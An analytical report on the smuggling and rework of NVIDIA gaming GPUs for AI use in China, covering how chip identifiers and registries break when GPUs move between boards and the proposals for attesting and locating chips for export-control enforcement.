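Reaching 2,000 cards a day would take more than the room in the footage, though. Spider's Web described dozens of cards on the benches. If there were 60, and each spent one to two hours there, the room would handle 240 to 480 cards in an eight-hour day, provided it never ran out of donors. Reaching 2,000 would therefore take about four to eight such rooms, all fully supplied.

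The supply of donor cards is a bigger problem for the claim. NVIDIA doesn't publish how many RTX 5090s it sells, but it reported gaming revenue of about $4.3 billion for the quarter ending in July 2025, or about $17 billion a year at that rate. Suppose NVIDIA receives $1,500 for the GPU and memory in each RTX 5090, which is a guess based on the card's $1,999 launch price. If the card brings in a tenth of gaming revenue, NVIDIA sells about 1.15 million of them a year, and 2,000 conversions a day would use up nearly two-thirds. If it brings in a fifth, conversions would use up about a third. Either share would be surprisingly large, because NVIDIA can't legally ship the card to China.

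The spending would be just as conspicuous. If workshops bought 2,000 donor cards a day, they would spend $7.6 million on them daily, the price of the 27 servers in the Earthmade order. In forty days they would spend more than the $300 million that prosecutors attribute to the whole Earthmade scheme. Smugglers may well be moving that much without getting caught, but they would need many suppliers of Earthmade's size, dealing mainly in gaming cards.

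Estimates of total smuggling are of limited help because it is unclear how much of the total is gaming cards. Rajaraman and colleagues cite $1 billion worth of NVIDIA GPUs reaching restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025, or $4 billion a year if the pace held. Donor cards for 2,000 conversions a day would cost about 70 percent of that annual figure. But Rajaraman and colleagues don't say whether the estimate includes gaming cards, and their own proposal covers data-center accelerators and excludes "consumer GPUs in homes". If the estimate leaves gaming cards out, a conversion trade of that size would have to be a second flow, nearly as large as the first. Gamers Nexus values the black market at billions of dollars a year, also without separating gaming cards from accelerators.

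So a sustained rate of thousands a day is possible but unlikely, while a few hundred on a busy day at one workshop is plausible. If three workshops each averaged 100 cards a day over 250 working days, they would convert 75,000 a year and spend $285 million on donor cards, which is in line with the smuggling cases that have reached court. The true number could be several times higher or lower, since nobody outside the trade knows how many workshops there are or how often they run short of cards.

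These figures don't measure how many cards were smuggled. Workshops can also convert cards that weren't smuggled, such as an RTX 4090 D bought in Shenzhen, and a smuggled RTX 5090 may stay on its original board and never be converted. A buyer with enough space can use ordinary cards without paying a workshop.

### Why the RTX 5090 became scarce

The cheapest RTX 5090 cost about $3,800 in May 2026, and by September the US price was around $6,000. When the workshop footage appeared a month later, several outlets blamed the workshops for the shortage.

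Memory is a better-documented cause, but its cost alone can't explain the increase. In May, NVIDIA was reportedly about to charge $300 more per card, only a sixth of the $1,800 by which the retail price had already risen. A memory shortage also limits how many cards anyone can build, and the price then depends on how much the remaining buyers are willing to pay.

NVIDIA also has a more profitable use for the same parts. RTX Pro 6000 workstation cards, built on the same die as the RTX 5090, sold for at least $16,000 in September 2026. The memory in one of them would supply three RTX 5090s, which would bring in about $6,000 at launch prices and use three dies instead of one. A company short of memory would favor the workstation card. NVIDIA's division of its supply is not public, but this preference could leave gaming cards out of stock even if every workshop in China closed.

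Conversion takes cards away from gamers, and the effect depends on the volume. NVIDIA sells 1.15 million RTX 5090s a year, so 75,000 conversions a year would take about 6.5 percent of them. That would raise the price of a scarce card somewhat but would hardly triple it. At 2,000 conversions a day, the workshops would be a leading cause of the shortage. The outlets that blamed them were in effect assuming the higher number.

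The timing also suggests that the workshops did not cause the steepest price rises, because at least one company was converting RTX 5090s on a factory line by July 2025, well before those rises. Its business may have grown since then, but expensive donor cards make conversion harder to justify. When a card costs $6,000, a workshop that ruins one in twenty loses an average of $300 per card it attempts, compared with $100 at the launch price.

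The prices of cheaper gaming cards would help separate the causes. Those cards also need GDDR memory, so a memory shortage should raise their prices. Conversion shouldn't affect their prices much, because workshops have little use for a small GPU.

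## What a serial number identifies and how rework breaks the record

The serial number on a graphics card identifies the finished card or its board. When a workshop moves the GPU to a new board, the number normally stays with the old one. The record for that number then describes a card that no longer has a processor, while the GPU runs elsewhere under another number or none. A card has other identifiers, from the print on its box to keys inside the silicon, and some of these move with the GPU.

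### From the box to the silicon

Card makers print the model name, and usually the serial number, on the box. These identify the card the maker packed, which may not be the card inside now. For example, RTX 5090 blower cards have been photographed with boxes for other models.

A guide from NVIDIA (2023) to the A100, the H100 and their versions for China places the card's label on the rear plate, near the bracket that holds the card in the case. The exact position varies, but the label is always visible and has a bar code. A rear plate usually unscrews from the board, so a genuine label can end up on a different card. In a comment on Tom's Hardware's *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU*, a reader described buying an RTX 4080 Super from Amazon that turned out to be a cheaper RTX 4070 Ti, even though the serial numbers on the box and the card matched. This is a single unconfirmed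 comment, but someone could have swapped the rear plates with a screwdriver.

Many cards also store the board serial number electronically, in a small memory on the board that NVIDIA calls the InfoROM. The InfoROM holds the board's part number too and, on some cards, a log that includes how long the card has run with its driver loaded. Because the log stays with the board, a GPU moved to a new board after three years of work would seem nearly new to a buyer who relied on the log.

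Every card of the same design can share a firmware version number, and a workshop that doubles a card's memory has to use different firmware. The version number therefore doesn't help to trace a GPU.

The markings on the package stay with the GPU when it is moved to another board. The markings on the die give the model and a date code. Every genuine RTX 4090 GPU of the same version has the same model marking, "AD102-300-A1", so that marking can't distinguish one GPU from another. The carrier also has a QR code in one corner, according to TweakTown's *Repair channel buys ASUS RTX 4090 for $222 and finds plastic die*. Factories often use such codes to track single parts, and this one may identify the individual package. An inspector would have to remove the cooler to read it.

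The last group of identifiers is in the silicon. Recent data-center GPUs contain a secret key for attestation, in which a chip proves its identity by answering a challenge. The key is part of the die, so a workshop that moves the chip moves the key with it.

| Identifier | What it identifies | Where it is after the GPU moves to a new board |
|---|---|---|
| Print on the box | The card the maker packed | With the box |
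| Serial label | The finished card | With the old board or its rear plate, unless someone moves it |
| Serial number in the InfoROM | The board | With the old board, unless someone copies it |
| Firmware version | A card design | With the old board; the new board has its own firmware |
| Marking on the die | A GPU model | With the GPU |
| QR code on the carrier | Possibly one package | With the GPU |
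| NVIDIA's UUID | One GPU | Probably with the GPU |
| Secret key in the silicon | One chip | With the GPU |

### What NVIDIA's software reports

The UUID, or universally unique identifier, is the least certain entry in the table. Programs can read it through NVML, the NVIDIA Management Library, which they also use to monitor and control GPUs. NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, part of the NVML documentation, defines both the UUID and the serial number.

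The "serial" field gives the board serial number, which has at most 29 characters and matches the label on the board. NVML reports it for "all products with an inforom". The UUID is a five-part hexadecimal number that NVML reports for all products, and it matches nothing printed on the board. NVIDIA calls both numbers immutable, which for the serial number can only mean that it doesn't change while the board stays intact.

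NVIDIA doesn't state whether the UUID comes from the silicon or from a memory chip on the board. In the documentation for nvidia-smi, a command-line tool built on NVML, NVIDIA recommends identifying a GPU by its UUID rather than its serial number, partly because several GPUs on one board may share a serial number. If each of those GPUs has its own UUID, the UUID belongs to the GPU rather than the board and probably survives rework. A workshop could check by comparing the UUID of a donor card with that of the converted card. The same test would show whether the "per device identifier" that NVML provides for GPUs of the Pascal generation (2016) or newer also moves with the chip.

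The serial field is least useful for GeForce cards, which workshops convert most often. NVIDIA warns that nvidia-smi gives "very limited information" about most of them and shows "N/A" where a card doesn't support a field. In *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one user found that every GeForce card in nvidia-smi output posted online by other people showed "N/A" as its serial number, while the user's own Quadro workstation card reported one. The sample wasn't systematic, and NVML has reported serial numbers for at least some GeForce cards. Still, an inspector checking a rack of gaming cards should expect to find the board serial number only on the label.

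The same forum user pointed out that many companies make GeForce cards and that NVIDIA probably doesn't coordinate their numbering. Two makers could then issue the same serial number. A chip registry would have to record the maker as well as the number, or it could contain duplicates even among cards that had never been reworked.

Counting serial numbers or UUIDs can also give the wrong number of chips. A board with two GPUs has one serial number, so a count of serial numbers would miss one of them. Some data-center GPUs can be split into several virtual ones, each with its own UUID, and a careless count of UUIDs would include the same chip more than once. Other fields that look like identifiers describe only a position. The PCI bus ID is the card's address in the computer, and the module ID distinguishes the GPUs on one server baseboard. A replacement card in the same slot can have the same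 bus ID as the old one.

An inspector who reads any of these numbers through ordinary software is also relying on a computer owned by the company under inspection, and that company controls the software that reports the number. This matters a great deal in an investigation, though little when an honest company is checking its own stock.

### When the markings are false

An inspector can open the card and read the markings on the chips instead of relying on the owner's software, but fake RTX 4090s show that these markings prove little.

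Tony of Northwest Repair, who fixed the cracked RTX 5090, received one of the best of these fakes from a customer who had bought it used on eBay. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 4090 sent for repair is a sophisticated fake* describes a completely nonworking Asus card on which someone had replaced the original markings on the GPU and all the memory chips. The GPU had the correct marking for an RTX 4090, the part numbers and logos looked right, and the board had no leftover soldering residue. Tony found the fraud only by examining the card under a microscope and comparing the small capacitors around the die with those on other GPUs.

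In an earlier case from the same repair shop, a fake RTX 4090 contained a re-marked GPU from an RTX 3080 Ti. The 3080 Ti's GA102 die comes in a package with the same solder layout as the 4090's AD102, so the older GPU fits on the newer board. Tom's Hardware wrote that only the position of a resistor on the carrier distinguished the two. A card can therefore have a genuine RTX 4090 board with a genuine serial number and still contain the wrong GPU.

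The card with the plastic GPU was a cruder fake. TweakTown reported that, besides the impossible production date, it had no QR code on the carrier and its capacitors were in the wrong places. Even so, the buyer learned this only after cleaning off the thermal paste between the GPU and the cooler.

Tony thought the re-marked card was too good for an ordinary workshop and probably came from the businesses that convert gaming cards for AI. A reader of Tom's Hardware replied that the job took little skill, since the chips didn't have to work. The reader is right that this makes the soldering much easier. Conversion workshops would have the equipment, and they do produce empty RTX 4090 boards, but anyone who strips a card for parts also ends up with an empty board, so the fake doesn't show who made it.

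All three fakes would have failed if the buyer had tried to run them. Running a card and measuring its speed is better evidence than reading its markings, because a forger can copy the markings but not the performance. But a speed test shows only the GPU's model, so to tell which individual GPU it is, an inspector needs an identifier from the silicon.

### A registry of 1,000 cards

The United States has no general registry of exported chips. BIS, which administers US export controls, has license applications and export filings, but these show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many it still has. Foreign data centers that BIS has approved in advance must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that BIS create a central registry of "chip serial numbers and ownership records".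 On NVIDIA's cards, the serial number identifies the board, so such a registry would list boards unless BIS also asked for another identifier.

Suppose a registry lists 1,000 gaming cards in one company's data center by board serial number. The company secretly sends 200 of them to a workshop, which successfully moves all 200 GPUs to new boards and sells the converted cards to a buyer elsewhere. The workshop returns the old boards and coolers to the company, which keeps 150 sets and sends 50 to a recycler, reporting those 50 cards as destroyed. Thirty of the converted cards carry serial numbers copied from donor cards whose boards are still on the company's shelves.

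| Cards | Old board | Number on the converted card | Registry entry | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Still has its GPU | – | In service | None |
| 120 | Empty, kept by the company | Not in the registry | In service | A live entry for an empty board, and a working chip with no entry |
| 50 | Shredded | Not in the registry | Destroyed | A chip recorded as destroyed that still runs |
| 30 | Empty, kept by the company | The donor's | In service | One number on two objects |

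The registry now lists 950 cards in service and 50 destroyed, but all 1,000 GPUs still work, and 200 of them belong to someone else. Its count of working chips is only 5 percent too low, but its location is wrong for 20 percent of them.

These errors have different consequences. If an empty board still has a live entry, the company appears to have computing power that it no longer has. A chip with no entry gives computing power to a buyer that may not be allowed to have it. When two objects carry the same number, an investigator who finds a converted card may conclude that it is the registered one and that the company has moved it. The company can then produce another object with the same number and a genuine label.

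The false record of destruction is the hardest to correct, because nobody has a reason to look for a chip that is recorded as destroyed. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) class verifying the decommissioning of obsolete AI chips as a "wicked" problem, meaning one that is open-ended and has no clear test of success. They contrast this with adding location features to a chip's firmware, which they consider a well-defined technical task. A witness at the shredder can confirm that a single card was destroyed, but getting every owner in every country to report retired chips and admit a witness is an open-ended problem.

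### What a count, a label check and a return request would find

An inspector who counts the cards at the company finds 950, the number in the registry, because the 150 empty boards have their coolers back on and look like complete cards. The company has a good reason to keep those boards, since selling them would leave the count 150 short and storing them takes only shelf space. A count at the buyer's site would find 200 cards where the registry lists none, but the inspector would need to know that the site existed.

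Checking labels at the company doesn't help, because all 950 are genuine and match the registry. At the buyer's site, an inspector checking labels would find 170 numbers that aren't in the registry and 30 that belong to the company. An unlisted number isn't proof of rework, since the card might be older than the registry or come from a maker that never reported it. The 30 reused numbers are stronger evidence, but only if the inspector can search the whole registry instead of one site's inventory.

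Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests. BIS or an accredited auditor would pick serial numbers from the registry at random and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline helps show that a chip was already in the country. Staff would check each chip against the records and send it back. A late or missing chip, or signs of tampering, would lead to an investigation.

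This should disrupt a data center very little. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year because of faults. They also suggest that BIS could lend the owner a replacement while a chip is away. This would demand more of the embassies, which would need secure storage and trained staff, so the proposal starts with a few countries where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

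In the example, 150 of the 950 cards listed as in service are empty boards. If BIS asks for ten at random, the chance that at least one is empty is about 82 percent, and with twenty it is about 97 percent. Random requests are much less likely to detect small thefts. If only ten of 1,000 boards were empty, the chance of finding at least one with twenty requests would be 18 percent. Repeating the twenty requests every month would raise the chance to about 91 percent over a year.

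Inspectors could pick an empty board and still not detect that it's empty. The company could send the board with its cooler and genuine label, and an embassy clerk who only compared the label with the registry would pass it. Avellar and Grunewald warn staff to watch for labels moved from one chip to another and for replicas with the right numbers. An empty board is harder to spot than either, because its label has never moved and nearly all of it is genuine. To detect it, the clerk has to plug the card in. The clerk should also check which GPU the card reports and how fast it runs, in case the board now has an older GPU.

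For the 30 duplicated numbers, the company might get a converted card back from the buyer and send that instead. It would work and have the right number, but it would be a two-slot blower card. If the registry also recorded the maker and model, the clerk would expect a large card with three fans.

| Check | At the company | At the buyer's site |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 950 found, 950 expected | 200 found, none expected |
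| Label check | All labels match | 170 unknown numbers, 30 registered to the company |
| Twenty return requests, labels only | Empty boards pass | No reach |
| Twenty return requests, cards switched on | 97 percent chance of finding an empty board | No reach |

BIS can send return requests only for serial numbers in the registry, and only to the owner listed there, so no request can reach the buyer. It also will not ask for the 50 cards recorded as destroyed. Return requests can show that GPUs are missing from the company, but an investigator still has to find out where they went.

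### Moving the label instead of the chip

Relabeling moves the serial number but not the chip. The best-known alleged example is the $2.5 billion Supermicro case. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced the indictment in March 2026 without naming the manufacturer, which Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) identifies as Supermicro. The defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro in 1993, Ruei-Tsang Chang of its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Supermicro is not a defendant and told Reuters that it had cooperated with investigators (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis). The law presumes the three men innocent.

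Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone. To hide the diversion from Supermicro's compliance staff, the defendants allegedly filled a Southeast Asian buyer's warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers. Some were on display during an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025.

The US Department of Commerce then arranged its own inspection. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), citing the indictment, dates it to December 2025. The US Department of Justice says that before the inspection, Sun and another broker unpacked dummy servers, put labels and serial-number stickers on them and their boxes, and repacked them. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from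 the facility's law firm during the inspection.

The dummy servers at the warehouse are much like the 150 empty boards in that they carry the expected numbers but have no working GPUs. Both could pass a count or a label check. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the equipment works, look for signs that someone has moved the stickers, and check the identity of the people showing them around. Testing the equipment would expose both dummy servers and empty boards. Looking for moved stickers would help only against the dummy servers, since nobody has touched the labels on the empty boards.

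The two kinds of deception leave different evidence where the hardware ends up. Prosecutors don't allege that anyone took the Supermicro servers' GPUs off their boards, so if an investigator found one of the real servers in China, its GPU boards should still have their original serial numbers, even if the sticker on the case was gone. The investigator could use those numbers to trace the server through the sales records to the order. On a converted card, the only board serial number belongs to the new board, and the GPU's original seller has no record of it.

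Relabeling on this scale also takes more work, because someone had to obtain thousands of replicas and prepare them for each visit. A company that sends its cards for conversion is left with a convincing stand-in for each one.

### Recording which chip was on which board

Rework breaks the record only if nobody wrote down which GPU was on which board. If each of the 1,000 entries had included both the board serial number and an identifier from the silicon, an inspector at the buyer's site could read the identifiers of the 200 converted cards and find all of them in the registry. The inspector would also see that 50 of them belonged to chips recorded as destroyed but still running. Where two objects had the same serial number, the silicon identifier would show which one had the original GPU. At the company, an inspector would be unable to read the listed identifiers from the 150 empty boards.

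The pair of numbers doesn't locate a chip, because someone still has to find the converted card and read its identifier in a way the owner can't fake. A mismatch doesn't prove a crime either, since a repair shop may move a GPU from a cracked board to a sound one, which gives the GPU a new board serial number. At the replacement rate in the supercomputing study, an owner of 1,000 data-center GPUs would replace four or five a year. A registry would need a simple way to report such changes, because the theft of a few GPUs at a time would otherwise be hidden among honest repairs.

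NVIDIA and its card makers do not appear to have said publicly whether they record these pairs. The nearest evidence is a sample record in the NVIDIA guide that shows what a server's management system can report about an A100-generation module. It lists the GPU and its board as separate parts with separate part numbers, so the format has room for both. But only the GPU entry has a serial number, which is probably a placeholder because it also appears in the guide's sample record for the server's baseboard. The record describes the hardware present when someone queries the system, so after a repair it would show only the new pair.

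For data-center cards, records pairing serial numbers with GPU identifiers may already exist in scattered places. NVML can report a card's serial number and UUID, so a company that saves both when it installs a server has linked the card to its GPU, provided the UUID does come from the silicon. Such records are less likely to exist for gaming cards. NVIDIA makes the GPU and another company usually makes the card, so neither has both numbers unless the card maker reads the GPU's identifier and saves it with the serial number. This would take little extra work because the maker has to run each card for its final test anyway, and the pairs for a million cards would fit in a file of less than 100 MB.

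An owner can record the pair at any time before a workshop removes the GPU from its board. For cards already converted, the pair survives only if the card maker or an earlier owner saved it.

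## Identifying and locating the chip itself

An identifier built into the silicon stays with the GPU when a workshop moves it to a new board. Several proposals would also use such an identifier to locate the chip, but gaming cards have almost none of the features required. The table shows whether each method still works after the GPU has moved and whether gaming cards have it now.

| Method | After the GPU moves to a new board | On gaming cards now |
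|---|---|---|
| Attestation key in the die | Still works | NVIDIA's service covers only data-center GPUs |
| Location from reply delays | Still works if the chip is online and answers | No |
| GPS receiver on the board | Stays with the old board | No |
| Electronic pairing of chip and board | Blocks or reveals the move | Apparently not |
| 5G radio in the GPU package | Still works | No, a proposal for data centers |
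| Fingerprint from manufacturing variation | Still works | No public NVIDIA service for it |
| Aging sensor in the die | Still measures wear, but doesn't identify the chip | No public NVIDIA service for it |
| X-ray and solder inspection | May reveal the move | Possible on any card |

### A secret key in the silicon

The simplest chip identifier is a number stored in fuses, tiny links in the silicon that factory equipment either breaks or leaves whole. The pattern is permanent and stays with the die. But any program that can read the number can also repeat it, so a dishonest owner could make a computer with no GPU report the right number.

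Attestation solves this with a pair of keys. The private key, which never leaves the chip, makes signatures that the public key can check but not make.

1. At manufacture, the maker stores a random secret in the die, or the die generates one. The private key comes from this secret.
2. The maker records the matching public key and signs a certificate that links it to the chip.
3. Later, a verifier sends the chip a challenge, a random number it hasn't used before.
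4. The chip signs the challenge, usually along with measurements of its firmware, and sends back the result.
5. The verifier checks the signature with the public key and checks the certificate against the maker's records.

A recording of an old answer is useless because the challenge is new each time.

NVIDIA's version is part of Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring service for data-center GPUs. According to NVIDIA's May 2026 description, a program on the server collects firmware measurements, which the GPU signs with a certificate stored on the device. Daily or on request, a remote NVIDIA service compares the measurements with the expected values for that firmware and returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA also runs a service that reports whether a certificate is valid, revoked or unknown. NVIDIA could in principle revoke a stolen GPU's certificate, and any later check would then flag the chip.

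A converted data-center card's signature would still identify the GPU correctly, but its firmware check might fail if the new board used firmware that NVIDIA never published. A registry that saved only "fail" would lose the GPU's identification, which matters because a known chip running unknown firmware is a good reason to suspect rework.

Attestation takes longer than reading a label because someone has to power up the chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and using attestation for confirmation.

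### Which GPUs can do it

Fleet Intelligence works with three generations of data-center GPU: Hopper (including the H100), Blackwell (including the B200) and Vera Rubin. It offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 also supports attestation, but through NVIDIA's separate confidential-computing system, which protects data while the GPU is processing it.

The A100 is too old for Fleet Intelligence to track, which is a serious gap. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer who avoids registration by spreading a training run over many small clusters. The 80 GB A100 was often the best chip for this because it is cheap and plentiful and has a lot of memory for its speed. Rahman recommends chip tracking as one countermeasure.

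The RTX 5090 is a Blackwell card, but NVIDIA limits the service to "data center-class" GPUs. The card has the same die as the RTX Pro 6000, so it may contain some of the necessary circuits. NVIDIA would still need to give each chip a key, keep the certificates and let software request signatures.

Chips already sold are harder to identify and locate. Avellar and Grunewald describe a firmware update that would give each chip a unique key, stored in a trusted platform module (a small security chip) or something similar. If that module were on the board, the key would stay behind when a workshop removed the GPU. The update would also depend on owners installing it, and someone who had just bought a smuggled card would have no reason to.

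*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats theft of the private key as the main security problem. Whoever extracted a chip's key could use any computer to answer challenges meant for that chip, so a chip in China could appear to be in Malaysia. Since each chip has its own key, a thief would have to repeat the extraction for every chip, unless the maker's database leaked.

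### How delay limits distance

Attestation identifies a chip but doesn't locate it. In delay-based location verification, a landmark server at a known place sends the challenge and measures how long the signed answer takes to come back. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 × *t* ÷ 2 kilometers away. A 10-millisecond round trip puts it within 1,000 km. The true distance is shorter because some of that time is spent in routers and in the chip itself.

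Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. Over fiber, an answer takes at least 3 milliseconds from Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, and at least 20 milliseconds from Sanya, one of the nearest cities in China, about 2,000 km away. An answer within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out China. Even if a smuggler used a radio link at the speed of light, the chip could be at most 1,500 km from Singapore.

Adding delay makes a chip look farther away, so it doesn't help a smuggler if the rule requires a fast answer. But a smuggler can exploit a cutoff that is too generous. If congestion sometimes makes genuine answers from Kuala Lumpur take 25 milliseconds, a verifier who accepts them all also accepts a chip 2,500 km away on a fast private line. An attacker who takes over a landmark server can falsify the times directly. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many landmarks near high-risk countries and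 registering each chip at a particular site.

The method can tell a data center 100 km outside China from one just inside it only if the data center answers within about a millisecond. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, as putting the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best. A signal in fiber travels 20 miles and back in a third of a millisecond.

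A GPS receiver would need a signal inside the building, and the owner could feed it a false one. CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that his team required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team found that only delay-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria, and that the alternatives fell short on security.

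### Cost and privacy

Avellar and Grunewald, citing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report *Location Verification for AI Chips*, put the cost of firmware development at under $1 million and of a network of landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over 100,000 GPUs, the network would cost $25 to $125 per GPU a year, which is little for a device that costs tens of thousands of dollars. They also report a rudimentary working prototype on the H100.

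CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is more guarded and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any of them. The result is strong, but it depends on the model's costs and detection rates. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up leads, and warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the shortcomings of delay-based checks.

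Scher and Thiergart note that the check may disclose only a chip's general location, and that the landmark server doesn't need to see the data the chip is processing. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including temperature, power use and how busy each GPU is, and NVIDIA could learn something about a customer's business from this data. A government that wanted only locations could require a much smaller program.

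Proposals differ on who would receive the location data. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the proposed Chip Security Act, points out that companies would hold the data and notify the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering. CSET proposes that an independent organization certified by BIS run the servers, because a chip seller has a conflict of interest in reporting its own customers. Gaming cards raise a harder privacy problem, because many are in private homes and the owner's address is personal information.

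Another objection is security, which R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* raises in its subtitle, "Building an Attack Surface". Software that answers outside requests could give an attacker a way in, and a flaw in it would affect every chip that used it. Avellar and Grunewald propose limiting the connection between the security hardware and the rest of the chip, which would reduce the risk if engineers built it correctly.

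Critics also question how useful it is to know a chip's location. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might serve an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Delay measurements can't distinguish these cases, but they can detect a GPU that has left Singapore, which is the narrower problem that smuggling and rework create.

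### NVIDIA's software and the chips that stay silent

NVIDIA first presented the service as an optional tool for data-center operators. In December 2025, Wccftech cited a company statement in reporting that the service could indicate the country in which a chip was running. Bill Foster, a member of the US House of Representatives, later said NVIDIA had told him privately that it could locate its AI chips, according to Βλαχάκης (2026), in *NVIDIA*.

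On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI servers) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The service already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. By comparison, Tavenner cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

Voltgrid News noted that NVIDIA gave no start date in the announcement. *Маячок в видеокарте?* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the company hadn't disclosed exactly how it calculates a location or said when the requirement would apply to GPUs already sold. The company had also announced nothing for GeForce owners. NVIDIA representatives had earlier spoken of estimating location from delays in communication with the company's servers.

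The program runs on the customer's own server, and Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the operator can disable or remove it. A neocloud that wants more chips from NVIDIA has a good reason to leave it running, but a buyer of smuggled chips doesn't, so a diverted chip will usually stop responding.

A chip in a box or a warehouse also can't respond, so the method can't detect diversion in transit. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). If a smuggler removes the GPUs and leaves the tracker in the packaging or the server, the tracker no longer shows where the GPUs are.

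A missed check-in can still be useful information if a registry lists which chips should be checking in. Suppose 100,000 GPUs must check in every week. At the fault rate in the supercomputing study, 0.45 percent a year, owners would replace about nine a week because of genuine faults, and an investigator could ask to see them. But if owners only had to check in once a year, a workshop could rebuild and sell a card months before anyone noticed.

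New US export rules add another layer of compliance for vetted customers in Malaysia, according to Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with customers there (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He said his company would adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped get approval for GPUs.

The same features have raised suspicion in China. Gamers Nexus reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China labeled some American graphics products a security risk and asked about US government backdoors. NVIDIA has published the source code of the program that customers install and describes the program as read-only. Antipov reports that the program can't switch off a GPU remotely. Customers can't learn from that code what the GPU's own circuits do. A Chinese buyer who distrusts those circuits may prefer a converted gaming card, because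 nobody has announced location checks for such cards.

### Tying the chip to its board

A maker could also try to prevent a GPU from being moved to another board. It would put a small security chip with its own private key on the original board and store the matching public key in the GPU. At startup the GPU would challenge the board, and if the response was wrong, the GPU would not run, would run slowly or would report the mismatch. Phone makers already pair some parts with a particular phone in this way.

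NVIDIA's gaming GPUs evidently aren't paired with their original boards in a way that stops them from working on others, because RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 GPUs run on workshop boards. Adding such pairing would require the card makers' cooperation. It could help with GPUs already sold only if they had permanent storage for the board's key.

Pairing also has a physical weakness, because a workshop that can move a GPU with more than a thousand solder joints can also move a small security chip. The maker could bury that chip inside the board or connect it to wires that break on removal. Either measure would make conversion slower and more expensive, so even imperfect protection could stop some of the trade.

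Strict pairing would also hurt repair shops, which would need the maker's permission and a pairing tool to move a working GPU from a cracked board to another one. Owners in China, where NVIDIA can't legally service restricted products, would have to scrap GPUs that still worked. If the GPU only reported a mismatch with its board, shops could still make the repair and a registry could record the new pairing.

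Scher and Thiergart discuss a stronger form of protection, in which a secure processor sits beside the AI chip inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They think developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. To prevent rework, the enclosure would have to cover the GPU package. If it protected only the secure processor, a workshop could remove the GPU and leave the processor and enclosure on the old board.

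An enclosure around the package would also have to let out 700 watts of heat from an H100, and a technician would have to open it to replace a failed cooler. That might be acceptable in a few large data centers, but hardly in gaming PCs, whose owners clean fans and replace thermal paste themselves. A numbered seal over the cooler's screws would be much cheaper. A broken seal shows that someone opened the card, but not why, and an inspector has to see the card to check the seal.

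### A radio inside the GPU package

5G CATS, a November 2026 proposal by Rajaraman and colleagues, combines identity, location and an off switch. It would put a 5G radio, the circuits that hold the key, and a lock on computation inside the GPU package, so all three would move with the GPU to a new board. 5G CATS rejects placing the radio anywhere else because an attacker could then lengthen the connection between the radio and the key.

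Each approved data center would have a private 5G cell run by a licensed carrier, not by the owner of the chips. At random times, a verifier sends a challenge through the cell. The chip seals its identity and the cell's identity into the answer. The verifier checks both, along with how long the answer took and the carrier's record of where the chip is connected. If everything matches, the verifier sends a lease, which is a signed permission to compute until a set time. Without a current lease, the GPU stops calculating.

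Checking a chip's location by how quickly it answers over a cellular network requires a low-latency radio link. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated an attacker who keeps the chip in a forbidden country and relays its signals over fiber to an approved cell. On ordinary 5G, answers from a chip that was really in the approved cell took 17 to 56 milliseconds, a spread that could hide roughly 3,900 km of fiber. On a low-latency version of 5G, the spread shrank to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 km of fiber. The table gives the share of answers the verifier rejected as too slow.

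| Fiber between the chip and the approved cell | Ordinary 5G | Low-latency 5G |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest chip) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 250 km | 0.1% | 99% |
| 1,000 km | 0.4% | 100% |
| 2,000 km | 100% | 100% |

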